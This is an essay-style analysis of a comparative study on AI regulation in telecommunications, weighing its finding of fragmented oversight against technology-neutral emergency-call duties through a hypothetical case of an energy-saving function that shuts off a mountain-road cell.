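*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares ten countries chosen for their importance, technological maturity and variety of legal traditions: China, the United States, India, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Australia. It examines each country's laws and policies on telecoms, cybersecurity, data protection and AI for provisions on AI failures, transparency, automated decisions, incident reporting and accountability.

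They found that the four bodies of law operate separately, with little coordination. Telecom law has hardly any provisions on AI, and most frameworks focus on security and data breaches. In China, for example, companies must report a major data security incident within two hours, and online services that could influence public opinion must register their recommendation algorithms. But no Chinese rule provides a dedicated way to report an AI failure in a telecom network.

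The method covers legal texts but not how regulators enforce them. A study that looks for provisions about AI will also tend to find gaps in laws that deliberately avoid naming any technology, such as the emergency-call duties in Australia, one of the ten countries.

The opposing view is based on these duties. An operator must connect emergency calls whether an engineer, a timer or a neural network controls the cell. Ofcom follows the same reasoning in regulating outcomes and leaving the technology to companies. Rules written for AI would soon go out of date, and operators could spend time arguing about whether particular software counts as AI.

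In the mountain road case, this view handles the first question well. The operator is equally accountable to the regulator whether an energy-saving function switches off the cell or an engineer does it by hand every night. The AI Act, which regulates AI specifically, would probably not apply to the function. Agarwal and colleagues are right that telecom laws seldom mention AI, but that does not mean nobody answers for AI's mistakes.

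The technology-neutral view works less well when no specific duty covers the harm. If the function had left the cell on but made it too slow for a video consultation with a doctor, the operator might have broken no rule. In most countries, the same is true of a wrong spam label. A neutral duty covers only the outcomes it lists, and legislators wrote most of these lists before software made so many small decisions about service.

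Telecom regulators also have authority mainly over operators in their own countries. If 30 operators in 20 countries use the vendor's function, each regulator sees at most the failures in its own country, and none would necessarily learn that the same software had ignored the same kind of list elsewhere. The finding of fragmented oversight is much stronger here, because someone needs to be able to order the vendor to fix a defect for all its customers. Product liability gives the vendor a reason to fix it, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

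A short addition to telecom law could deal with the mountain road case without defining AI. Before introducing any system that can switch off cells automatically, an operator would have to show that the system cannot remove an area's last emergency coverage. ACMA has directed Optus to explain how it tests for outages before changing its systems, which suggests that a regulator can already demand at least some of this evidence.
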